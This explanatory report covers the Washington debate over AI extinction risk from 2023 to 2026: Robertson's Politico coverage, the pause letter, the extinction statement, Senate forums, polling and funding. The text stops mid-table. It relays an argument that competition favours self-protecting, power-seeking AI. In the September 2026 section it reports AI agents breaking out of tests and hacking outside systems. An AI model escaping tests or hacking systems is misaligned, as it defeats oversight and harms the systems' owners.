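# Derek Robertson's Digital Future Daily and the debate over AI extinction risk in Washington

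## Who is Derek Robertson, and how did AI extinction become a Washington subject in 2023?

Derek Robertson is a journalist who wrote for Digital Future Daily, a newsletter on technology and power from the political news organisation Politico. He was working there in 2023, when prominent scientists and company heads told governments that artificial intelligence (AI) might wipe out humanity. Most of the public argument began with two documents. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale dangers, published an open letter (the pause letter) asking AI companies to pause training of their strongest systems for six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement (the extinction statement) ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear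 war.

Existential risk, in this debate, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss includes outcomes that people would survive, such as a world in which AI systems hold power and humans cannot take it back. Present harms are the damage AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, fraud, disinformation and labour abuses. Investigators can document these harms, but the case for existential risk has to rest on arguments about systems that companies have yet to build, because nobody can observe an extinction in advance.

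### Robertson and Digital Future Daily

Robertson's background is more that of a magazine writer than a technical specialist. The fullest public summary of his career is SXSW's *Derek Robertson*, a speaker biography for an event on 10 March 2024. Participants in SXSW, a technology and culture festival in Austin, supply their own descriptions. This one describes him as reporting for Digital Future Daily on where emerging technology, politics and Silicon Valley culture meet, and contributing to Politico Magazine. Before that he had written for The Atlantic, The New Republic and The Ringer, served as digital editor of Indianapolis Monthly, and taught at Indiana University-Purdue University Indianapolis.

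The newsletter was young when the AI warnings came. Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, published a staff memo in which Sudeep Reddy, Politico's global managing editor, named the editor Steve Heuser as the newsletter's architect. Reddy called its subject "the next wave of technology" and wanted it to become a lasting franchise. The memo is undated, but Reddy put the launch in "this spring", most likely the spring of 2022. He didn't specify the intended readers, but Politico's stated ambition of covering tech power "from Silicon Valley to Washington" suggests people who work in one place and need to know what is happening in the other.

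Robertson covered many subjects in the newsletter besides AI. The Benton Institute, which follows communications policy, lists short abstracts of his pieces on a page titled *Derek Robertson*. They cover crime in the metaverse (shared virtual worlds), venture capitalists running for the US Senate and, later, smartphones in California's classrooms and Elon Musk's quarrel with Brazil's judges. The abstracts run to at least the summer of 2024, and AI takes up more of the list over time. The newsletter also had a regular five-question interview. Steven Renderos, who runs the advocacy group MediaJustice, was interviewed in an edition noted in MediaJustice's *Steven Renderos Featured in Politico’s Digital Future Daily*. He was asked, among other things, what government could be doing about technology and which book had shaped his idea of the future.

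Robertson came to the subject through automation's effect on jobs. In December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he interviewed the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu for Politico's technology podcast. MIT's notice of the episode, *Will robots take your job — or bump you into a new one?* (2022), describes the topic as the "jobless future" that many people predict from automation, and why it has not arrived. The interview came just before a year of much larger fears about AI, but the notice does not report what either man argued, so it would be a stretch to infer Robertson's view of extinction from it.

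The same caution applies to Robertson's work generally. This report's account of his coverage relies on abstracts, quotations in other publications and primary documents, not full editions of the newsletter. Abstracts give the topic and sometimes the thesis, but they leave out the qualifications and seldom show whether a striking phrase was Robertson's or came from someone he was describing.

Robertson's current work is unclear. The Washington Examiner's author page *Derek Robertson* lists articles from August 2025 to February 2026, nearly all of them on books, films and television. One of them, the review *Chuck Klosterman probes the meaning of football* (2026), identifies its author only as "a writer based in New York". The critic may be the same man, but the name is common, and neither page mentions Politico or otherwise confirms the link.

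### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter of 22 March 2023 called on all AI labs to stop immediately, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had just released. Akhil (2023) gave the reasons in *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*, the institute's newsletter of 31 March. AI was already causing harm through discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons, theft of intellectual property, and damage to labour markets and the environment. Meanwhile, companies were training stronger models on more data and with more computing power. Many of them openly aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can compete with the best humans at almost any task, while cutting ethics and safety staff. Akhil argued that no single company could forecast what this would do to society, and that societies needed time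 to adapt.

The word "extinction" does not appear in that newsletter or in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The closest the FAQs come is a warning about "super-powerful, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable" systems. The institute made its public case largely from harms that readers could already see, though people remember the letter as the moment when existential risk went public, and the institute itself later described it that way.

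The FAQs also explain that the pause would cover only the largest training runs, which very few companies could afford, and not AI research as a whole or products already on the market. Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", so the institute proposed that the pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of total computation, which it said most researchers accept as a good proxy for a system's power. The institute believed that the labs would privately welcome a pause and kept going because their rivals did. If they all made a public commitment together, none would fall behind by keeping it.

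It cited the Asilomar conference of 1975 as a precedent. Biologists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) over safety fears, and at the conference they agreed which experiments to prohibit and how to do the rest safely. The parallel is imperfect because the scientists at Asilomar were restraining their own research, whereas the institute was asking companies to pause in the middle of a commercial race.

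Critics asked whether other countries would use the pause to catch up. The institute replied that six months was too short for that, but it also conceded that the new rules it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". These answers are in tension, because the pause would also be too short to set up a regulator. The institute dealt with this by treating the pause as a way to gather political will rather than as the time to put the rules in place.

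The rules in question were six proposals, and they outlasted the pause as a policy agenda:

- regulatory authorities dedicated to AI;
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
- watermarks and other ways to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models, together with auditing and certification;
- liability for harm that AI causes;
- public funding for technical research on AI safety;
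- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy.

Few items on this list depend on believing that AI could cause extinction. Liability and audits are as useful to a victim of fraud or of a biased decision as to someone worried about a runaway system.

Counts of the letter's signatories vary. Akhil reported over 30,000 on 31 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors in FAQs that carry the same date, though it continued to update them. The institute's *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* still gave the total as "30,000+" in September, but a figure of over 50,000 has also circulated. Verification may explain some of the gap. The letter leaked onto social media before its planned release, and pranksters added the names of people who had not signed. The institute then tightened its checks and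 vouched for the names displayed at the top of the list.

The letter got its weight from the names at the top: the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Musk. Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organisations had advised the institute's staff on the text. Everyone else saw it only when the institute asked them to sign, and some later hedged their support in public.

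Thirty-seven experts who signed the letter later explained why in interviews and questionnaires. Most agreed with its spirit, but many had neither expected nor wanted an actual pause, and existential risk was not their main concern. Some hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. Others wanted to hurry regulators along, or to correct public portrayals of AI as either miraculous or catastrophic. They were all alarmed at how fast companies were releasing systems that nobody fully understood, after very little testing. Their concerns included convincing falsehoods, people growing attached to chatbots, jobs disappearing faster than society could adjust, and the power of a few large firms. Thirty-seven experts cannot represent tens of thousands of signatories, but their answers show that people who signed did not necessarily believe AI could cause human extinction, so the number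 of signatures is not a reliable measure of how many people feared it.

The pause "never materialized," the Future of Life Institute wrote six months after the letter, and competition between AI companies had, if anything, grown fiercer. This is roughly what the institute's own diagnosis would predict, since a lab that keeps going because the others do has no reason to stop for an appeal that binds none of them. The institute still credited the letter with starting the public conversation about existential risk, though it was judging its own campaign. The letter did come out during a busy week for AI in Washington, when the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. The idea of a pause is still being discussed. The institute's newsletters for July and August 2026 had items on AI companies' responses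 to a pause and on more than 1,000 of their employees asking for a slowdown option.

### The extinction statement

Two months after the letter, a new one-sentence statement focused on extinction, a word the institute had left out of its publicity. The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...".

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists leaders of the companies racing to build AI among the signatories, an important difference from the letter. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with executives from Microsoft and Google. Meta's leaders did not sign. Bengio and Russell signed again, now with Geoffrey Hinton, who like Bengio holds the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The centre confirmed signatures by email or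 personal contact, a sensible precaution after the trouble with the letter.

The centre's press release doesn't explain why the statement was only one sentence long. Judging by who signed, the most likely reason is that a short statement could attract a broad coalition. Lab chiefs could agree that a danger deserved attention without calling for a halt to their own next models, as the pause letter would have required. The signatories named no measure, deadline or responsible authority, and they did not say how likely extinction was or how it would come about, so two people could sign and still oppose each other on every bill in Congress.

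The reasoning appears elsewhere, for example in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, published the following week. One argument there, from the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, is based on natural selection, which operates wherever individuals vary, pass on their characteristics, and spread more successfully when they are fitter. AI systems meet all three conditions, since developers copy what works and drop what does not. Competition therefore favours systems that replace human labour over systems that assist it. It would also favour systems that protect themselves and seek power, even at humanity's expense. The argument is most open to challenge over what counts as "fitter". Developers, customers and governments decide which systems spread, and if they reward safety, then safe systems are the fit ones. Hendrycks answers that competitive pressure keeps them from choosing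 freely, the same problem the pause letter had run into.

The debate was also about timing. Hinton had long thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but by 2023 he no longer did. OpenAI thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. These shortened forecasts probably mattered more to policymakers than any theory of selection, because Congress can put off acting on a danger that is half a century away.

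The Center for AI Safety also warned of risks other than extinction. In the press release, Hendrycks named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks. The center also backed proposals, including legal liability for developers and a human power to override automated decisions, from the AI Now Institute, a research group better known for its work on present harms. These endorsements were separate from the statement, and none of its signatories had signed on to them. The critics' main charge became that talk of extinction still drew attention away from present harms.

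Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quickly shared the statement and wrote that the government was looking "very carefully" at it. In Washington, the centre noted, the White House press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI only a few months earlier. Now the Biden administration's 2023 research and development plan for AI called for more work on the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence". The statement almost certainly did not prompt that line, because a federal research plan takes longer than a week to write. The mood had begun to change before the scientists and chief executives signed. On 13 September, more than a dozen technology executives came to advise lawmakers at the first of Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forums.

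## What does the available record show about Robertson's framing?

Altman and Musk both attended that first forum. The Benton Institute lists abstracts of five pieces on AI by Robertson, and the earliest, published two months after the forum, is about the two men. The other four date from January to July 2024. The five pieces show which sides of AI politics he picked out once Washington had begun to take the subject seriously. None comes from the spring of 2023, so they don't show what he thought of the pause letter or the extinction statement. They also don't show his opinion of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good and parts of which prioritize existential risk.

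### The power of a few founders

The Benton Institute (2023) lists "Why Altman and Musk pose a problem for Washington" under November 2023, the month OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and reinstated him within days. Musk had bought Twitter the year before. Robertson saw in both upheavals the "society-shaping power" of a very small group in Silicon Valley.

Judging by the abstract, his reasoning is about how companies make decisions. A traditional American corporation is a bureaucracy that works by consensus, so no one person's temperament matters much, while personalities and private fortunes matter far more in a start-up. A reader can infer that Washington officials who negotiate with a start-up are in effect negotiating with its founder, and that any agreement lasts only until he changes his mind or his board removes him.

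This argument applies to a social network as well as to an AI lab, and it doesn't depend on whether AI could kill anyone. OpenAI's board governed a non-profit with a mission to build AGI safely, and many people at the time thought the dismissal was the result of a dispute about safety. Robertson may have discussed that in the full edition. His worry about concentrated power doesn't put him on either side of the debate. Some of the experts who signed the pause letter shared it, and so do many people whose main concern is present harms.

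### Was AI becoming a party issue?

Robertson seems to have opened "Poll: AI is looking more partisan" with a reporter's relief that frontier technology was "decidedly less partisan than most policy issues", then warned that this "might be changing." The piece most likely dates from January 2024, because the Benton Institute lists it next to a Politico story about which federal agency would investigate OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. The Washington Examiner's *FTC and DOJ reportedly pushing for investigation into Microsoft’s $10 billion partnership* (2024) picked up that story on 19 January.

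The pollster was almost certainly the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which had surveyed voters four days earlier. *Progressives and conservatives have competing visions for technology's future*, an undated article in the conservative outlet The Blaze, covers an AIPI poll and begins with the same three examples of frontier technology as Robertson's abstract, in the same order.

AIPI is an advocate as well as a pollster. Daniel Colson founded the think tank to press for policies against AI catastrophe and extinction, and it openly treats polling as a way to win influence with lawmakers. It introduced itself in 2023 with a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters, described in the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. Seventy per cent agreed with what was nearly a copy of the extinction statement. Seventy-six per cent thought AI could eventually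 threaten the existence of the human race, and the parties barely differed: 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans. (The release gives the share who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% in one place and 86% in another, so its figures need some care.)

In the January poll, AIPI asked 1,021 voters to choose between a candidate who supported regulating AI because its risks were so large and one who wanted a hands-off policy because the potential economic benefits were so significant. The first candidate won by 76% to 24%, with the support of 71% of Republicans, according to the AI Policy Institute's *New Poll*. AIPI also asked whether government should be "doing more" or "doing less" to regulate AI, and "more" won by 77% to 23%. Seven Letter's *Artificial Intelligence Public Polling* (2024), a slide presentation that collects AI polls, reports that 82% of Democrats and 75%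 of Republicans chose "more".

The poll offers little evidence of a partisan divide. Its margin of error was 5.1 points for the whole sample and would be nearly nine for a party that made up a third of it, so a seven-point gap could be chance. The answers to both questions also add up to 100%, so AIPI apparently reported no "don't know" responses, and people who had never thought about AI policy may have had to pick a side. When AIPI asked voters whether they trusted Joe Biden or Donald Trump more on AI, and let them say they were unsure, 36% chose that answer, more than chose either man.

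Colson described all this as a "lack of voter polarization". If Robertson was writing about the same poll, he and the pollster drew opposite conclusions from it, though both could be right. The Blaze reported that trust in Biden or Trump on AI followed party lines, and that Democrats were more optimistic than Republicans about AI's effect on society but also wanted more regulation. Voters could agree that somebody should regulate AI and still disagree about who should do it and who would gain from AI. In Seven Letter's slides, 66% expected AI to be good for big companies, and only 44% expected it to be good for working-class people.

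The parties have since become more divided in their attitudes to AI companies, though at first they moved closer together in their general worry about AI. In a Pew Research survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, whereas in 2021 and 2023 Republicans had been about 15 points more likely to be concerned. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and Axios (2026) put the gap at 12 points two years later.

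The AI Policy Institute's recent polls show a similar contrast. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. But when the institute asked about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge signed by Trump and six AI companies, 88% of Republicans supported it and only 60% of Democrats did. The partisan gap was five points on the off switch and 28 on the safety measure linked to Trump. Robertson's tentative forecast has held up much better for voters' judgments of the people in charge of AI than for their views on the rules themselves.

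### The Senate's road map

"Voters like the Senate's AI 'road map,' with an asterisk" appears to date from June 2024, judging by its place in the Benton Institute's listings. The road map was the policy plan from the AI Insight Forums. Robertson's abstract describes Washington as "fumbling" through possible rules on global competition, deepfakes and the government's own use of AI, while the technology develops quickly and with little oversight. This is the closest he comes in the five abstracts to a complaint of his own about the lack of regulation.

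The poll behind this piece was probably AIPI's as well. Between 1 and 5 June, it described the Senate's priorities to 1,481 voters and asked for a ranking. The AI Policy Institute's *New Poll* on the road map reported that 67% favoured monitoring to keep AI out of adversaries' hands and 63% favoured safety testing of powerful systems, but just 30% favoured federal money for AI research. Research money was a large part of the plan, which called for $32 billion a year. The low support for it would justify an asterisk, though the abstract doesn't explain which reservation Robertson had in mind.

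AIPI led its announcement with a different result. The poll offered voters four broad approaches to AI, from pausing the technology to leaving companies free, and 80% preferred mandatory safety measures, with a government board to certify new models before release. Only 24% preferred self-regulation, with prosecution if someone used a model illegally. These two figures add up to more than 100%, so voters cannot each have picked a single approach, although AIPI described the question as a forced choice. The 80% is better read as broad approval of mandatory safety measures than as a large majority choosing them over the alternatives.

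Results in polls like this depend heavily on the alternatives offered. In AIPI's 2026 survey, 63% chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's when the only other choice was no regulation, but just 21% chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory standards.

The party breakdown from June 2024 is more useful than the headline, because AIPI asked about present harms and extreme risks in the same poll:

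| Measure | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules against AI misinformation | 80% | 59% | 21 |
| Disclosure of AI in political advertisements | 73% | 53% | 20 |
| Privacy protections | 78% | 65% | 13 |
| Mandatory safety measures and government certification of advanced models | 84% | 76% | 8 |
| Protection for employees who leak safety concerns | 75% | 68% | 7 |
| Security against theft of the most powerful models | 84% | 84% | 0 |

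The parties differed most over misinformation and political advertising, which are present harms, and least over the dangers that AIPI was founded to fight. This may be partly because Democrats and Republicans were already arguing over who decides what counts as misinformation, a dispute that has little to do with AI. Still, a senator looking for votes from both parties in 2024 would have found more agreement on securing powerful models than on regulating deepfakes.

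Accountable Tech, which campaigns for consumer protections, also found the public on its side. It commissioned a poll on the same road map from Data for Progress (2024), which questioned 1,225 likely voters in late June. Accountable Tech's *Public Support for AI Consumer Protections* (2024) reported that a strong majority thought Congress should not fund AI innovation until it had passed consumer protection laws. This is compatible with the support for safety testing that AIPI found when it asked about catastrophe. But neither poll helps much in deciding which problem voters would put first, and a reporter who covers one such poll on its own adopts the pollster's choice of subject.

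### Trump and his allies

Robertson's other piece from June 2024, "It's Trump's 'technopoly' now", starts from an interview in which Trump called AI "a superpower" and also "very disconcerting". Robertson argues that because Trump reverses himself so often, he is best judged by what stays constant, which in his dealings with Silicon Valley was an affinity for its habit of moving fast and worrying later. Trump had also mentioned receiving $12 million for his campaign from unnamed "super-geniuses" in the Bay Area. Robertson saw this as marking Trump as the standard-bearer of the industry's right-leaning, cryptocurrency-loving wing.

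So Robertson gave more weight to Trump's temperament and backers than to his words about AI. Events soon supported this reading, and "disconcerting" proved not to be a sign of caution. In July, Republicans promised in their platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, calling it "dangerous" and an obstacle to innovation. Fortune (2024) noted that Trump had been signalling this since soon after Biden signed the order, and that his running mate, JD Vance, had ties to Silicon Valley figures who wanted less regulation.

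The promise was politically risky if the AI Policy Institute's polling is right. *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support President Biden's Executive Order on AI* reports that in a survey of 1,132 registered voters, 71% thought testing and monitoring of large training runs was important and should be stronger. Only 10% thought such requirements put undue restrictions on companies.

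Robertson took up that tension in "What voters want on AI from Trump", which the Benton Institute lists between entries dated 24 and 26 July 2024. The abstract describes a poll in which nearly 1,000 people rated the sometimes conflicting views of Trump and his allies. It attributes the poll to an "Artificial Intelligence Polling Institute", apparently a slip for AIPI, and gives no question wording or figures for the results. Robertson thought the results might trouble supporters of open-source AI, who want anyone to be able to download and modify models, and accelerationists, who want development to go as fast as possible. More surprisingly, he thought they might also trouble Republicans who were ready to support Trump.

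AIPI later used a similar design, asking people to choose between Musk's plan to build AI infrastructure while managing catastrophic risks and the investor Marc Andreessen's hands-off approach. Respondents preferred Musk's plan by 62% to 11%. Both men were Trump supporters, but the question described only Musk's approach as "managing catastrophic risks," and that wording probably explains part of the margin.

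### Power more than technology?

The five abstracts suggest that Robertson treated AI risk mainly as a question of who holds power and how coalitions form. He wrote about founders whom no institution restrains, voters dividing by party, a Senate plan and its public, a candidate's donors, and a split between that candidate's allies and the electorate. None of the abstracts explains how an AI system works or fails, so they don't show whether he also treated the risk as a technical question.

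His writing on other subjects follows the same pattern. He traced Vance's politics to venture capital, economic nationalism and Catholic integralism (the view that the state should serve the church's moral teaching), and he treated the contest between Trump and Kamala Harris as a choice between two futures shaped by California. Earlier items on the Benton Institute's list cover Republican senators who wanted to subsidise technology companies to gain an edge over China, and Tom Wheeler, a former telecommunications regulator who wanted new agencies with broad powers over the industry.

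The word "risk" is harder to justify, because deepfakes are the only specific danger in the five abstracts, and they appear in a list of things Congress might regulate. The abstracts better support the claim that Robertson covered the politics of AI as a contest for power than the claim that he thought the danger of AI was a matter of power. A reporter could write all five pieces whether he believed extinction was likely or thought the idea was nonsense.

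Even the narrower claim may reflect his employer's focus more than his own, since almost anyone writing for a newsletter on technology and power would produce a similar record. The Benton Institute also chose what to list for its own reasons, and an edition explaining how a language model learns would have been a less obvious choice.

A few items don't fit this pattern. Robertson's listed pieces include a question-and-answer edition with Jenna Leventoff of the American Civil Liberties Union, who called AI "both overhyped and a little bit under-hyped". Her answer was about the technology's merits rather than anyone's power. In the same week as the piece on Trump's voters, Benton also listed a five-question Politico interview with Elizabeth Kelly of the US government's AI Safety Institute, without naming the interviewer. If Robertson conducted it, he was questioning an official whose job was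 AI safety. The full editions would show what he asked people like Kelly, and whether he pressed them on how a model might fail or who would have authority to stop it.

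## What did Washington do with the warnings, and who funded the advice?

The Senate began by inviting people in to talk. In June 2023, within weeks of the extinction statement, Schumer announced a framework for AI policy and said the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough for a technology moving this fast. He promised a series of private sessions instead, called the AI Insight Forums, which he hosted with Martin Heinrich, a fellow Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young.

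Schumer justified the forums in *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum* by arguing that Congress tends to ignore problems this hard and leave them to someone else, and that waiting until AI had taken hold in society would be too late. An ordinary hearing also belongs to a single committee, whose members question a few witnesses on camera, while AI affects the work of most committees. The forums let any senator hear from many guests. Schumer said the committees would still "lead the way" once everyone had listened and learned.

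### The AI Insight Forums

Nine forums took place between 13 September and 6 December 2023, with 165 guests by the count of Lazzaro (2023), in *2023’s most pleasant surprise*. The first was a general opening. The other eight covered:

- innovation;
- high-impact uses, such as health and finance;
- the workforce;
- privacy, liability and open-source AI;
- elections and democracy;
- transparency and copyright;
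- "doomsday scenarios";
- national security.

The guest list drew complaints before the opening session. The Senate expected Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, along with a few ethics researchers. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, said this was the group to invite when staffers "want pictures with tech industry AI celebrities". Lazzaro (2023), in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I*, noted that many of these executives welcomed regulation in public while their lobbyists fought it in private. Schumer called the group "very balanced" and pointed to its sceptics from labour and civil rights organisations.

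The balance of attendees varied a good deal between sessions. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, counted 13 union representatives among the 127 people who attended the first seven forums. The national security forum was the most lopsided, with two civil liberties groups and one union among guests drawn largely from technology and defence companies. Schumer put his first questions there to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and most of the industry guests asked for more federal money. Matthew Biggs, the union president, objected to spending billions on "something that we're not even sure about".

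The closed sessions also had defenders, including Mike Capps, who runs the software company Howso and spoke at the seventh forum. He thought senators asked better questions without cameras because nobody was trying to create a partisan television moment, and he saw about 80 congressional staff taking notes. The secrecy was unlikely to hurt an industry guest like Capps, but it hurt everyone outside, who had to rely on written statements and guests' recollections to learn what company heads had told the people who might regulate them.

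### Thirty seconds on doomsday

A separate session on the last day covered extinction. The 17 guests included Bengio, Russell, staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The investors Andrew Ng and Martin Casado also attended, along with a union technology specialist and the head of Data & Society, a research group.

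Schumer began by giving each guest up to thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)", slang for one's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, and a matching "p(hope)". Bourgon's p(doom) was in double digits, but he thought the exact figure hardly mattered because the odds of a coin flip and of Russian roulette are both unacceptable. Hodan Omaar, of a think tank that promotes innovation, ranked the danger with other unproven risks, such as a particle accelerator creating a black hole. Russell rejected the question. He told Miller that doom is "a decision problem" because people are choosing what happens, not forecasting it like the weather.

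Russell also noticed that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with money at stake. This is one participant's account, and he is a leading advocate of the opposite view. His observation counts somewhat against the suspicion that companies play up extinction to win rules that would burden smaller rivals. Guests said the group quickly dismissed that suspicion, but the group included OpenAI and Anthropic, so it was not neutral on the question.

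According to Okezue Bell, who runs the youth technology group Fidutam, the sharpest dispute was over whether AGI should be the main worry. Some guests argued that addressing discrimination and disinformation now would prevent larger dangers later. Miller lists only two senators in attendance besides the hosts, whereas The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) puts attendance across the forums at more than 60.

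### The road map of May 2024

The four host senators published their road map in May 2024. On extreme risk, it mostly asked committees to do more work. They were to define AGI, estimate how likely it was and how large its risks would be, and base a policy on the answers. They were also to work out when the law should require developers to test a model before release. The senators didn't propose a regulator or a licence, or endorse a pause. Their request for research money was much more definite.

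This outcome followed from the format. Young had been "frankly a little surprised" by how little the participants disagreed about government's role, but agreeing is easy when nobody has to vote on a text. Rounds said after the last forum that the committees should now "step in and say what they have an interest in". Leaving the question of extinction to them returned it to the process that Schumer had called too slow.

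### Who paid for the advice?

Much of the expertise on extreme risk available to Washington came from organisations funded by Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and is the largest funder associated with effective altruism. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which had a fellow or specialist at each of the last two forums. In 2022 it gave about $5 million to the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction statement.

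Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which recruits specialists in AI and biotechnology and trains them in how government works. Horizon pays them while they serve in congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks, so an office can have an expert without spending from its own budget.

Critics say this arrangement gives funders influence even if they never issue instructions. Few congressional offices can afford an AI specialist, so whoever supplies one helps determine which problems the senator hears about. If the same donor also pays for the research the specialist reads, that donor's priorities can look like expert consensus. In a November 2025 headline, the Washington Examiner charged that an "Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit" had "secured influence" by placing fellows in key offices.

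Critics also object to the funder's ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its head at the time, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. A funder with such ties could favour rules that large labs can meet but newcomers cannot.

Defenders answer that Open Philanthropy publishes its grants and that fellows take their orders from the offices where they work. Outside organizations have paid for congressional fellows for decades, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science since 1973. Defenders also argue that government neglects risks like extinction because the victims would include people not yet born, who have no lobbyists, while AI companies have many. They say the work needed funding and that for years hardly anyone else would provide it.

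Disclosing the funding removes the secrecy but doesn't stop funders from shaping the agenda. An honest fellow can still think first of the danger that brought him into the field. But a list of placements isn't evidence of influence, which would require comparing what offices did with fellows and what they did without them. The road map offers a rough test. If the money was meant to secure strict rules against extinction, the most it had achieved by the middle of 2024 was a request that committees define their terms.

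The argument has since spread to the right. *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), in the Washington Examiner, traces Humans First, a campaign for AI regulation, to a project of the Center for AI Safety with early money from Open Philanthropy. The campaign began with a cross-party meeting in a New York church hall in March 2026. A month later it relaunched as a conservative group under Amy Kremer, an organiser of the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists signed the group's letter asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful models before release.

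Some of Trump's other allies called it "astroturf", a big donor's campaign made to look like a grassroots one. Kremer replied that the group had become independent before she joined, that it had taken nothing from Moskovitz, and that he had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years. Her reply covers who funds the group now, but not where the campaign came from. But she joined because of her concern about chatbots that manipulate children or help adults to kill themselves, and parents can care about those dangers without a billionaire's influence.

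The same article cites a much larger figure, $5.9 billion over six years, from the Bull Moose Project, a Trump-aligned advocacy group. This is a poor measure of spending on AI policy because it includes left-of-centre political causes and grants to non-profits in general, and effective altruists give heavily to global health.

A leaked draft bill gave both sides evidence in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the text Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers was much weaker than a bill already in the House, and might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. A company with a reputation for safety was using its access to ask for light rules, much as critics had predicted. Yet AI safety advocates were among the draft's loudest opponents, which would be unlikely if they were working for the company.

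### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, gave the warning that finally alarmed Congress. He wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working to make AI systems behave as intended, agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%.

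Neither man was offering a new argument. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's post, with over 100 million views, to a similar one from OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024, which drew 6.1 million. He thought that anger over data centres and electricity bills had prepared the audience, and that a belief can spread because people keep encountering it, whether or not it is true. So the size of the reaction is not evidence that Coxon was right. The evidence had changed, however, because AI agents had by then broken out of tests and hacked outside systems. Those incidents were real, though some way short of extinction.

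Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell", and Anna Paulina Luna, a House Republican, asked for a special session. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) found less urgency among leaders. The House had four working days left before the midterm elections, and its Republican leaders planned a vote on data centres but nothing broader. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of those who make them. *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Trump said he had no such concerns.

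A deal in the Senate looked close for about a week. Negotiators from both parties were discussing a requirement that AI companies show they were taking reasonable precautions. Their draft would also have let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, but it would have overridden state AI laws. On 16 September a coalition asked the Senate for binding standards and independent audits, and warned it not to trade strong state laws for weak federal ones. The coalition's letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), described the risks as "plausibly existential". Its signatories included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, but also Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, which were known for their work on more ordinary harms.

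The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. In the House, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached a floor vote by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Bernie Sanders went furthest, with a bill to ban superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) permanently and create a cabinet department to police the industry.

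### Three proposals, no law

By early December Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them:

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who evaluates models | Main requirement |
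|---|---|---|---|
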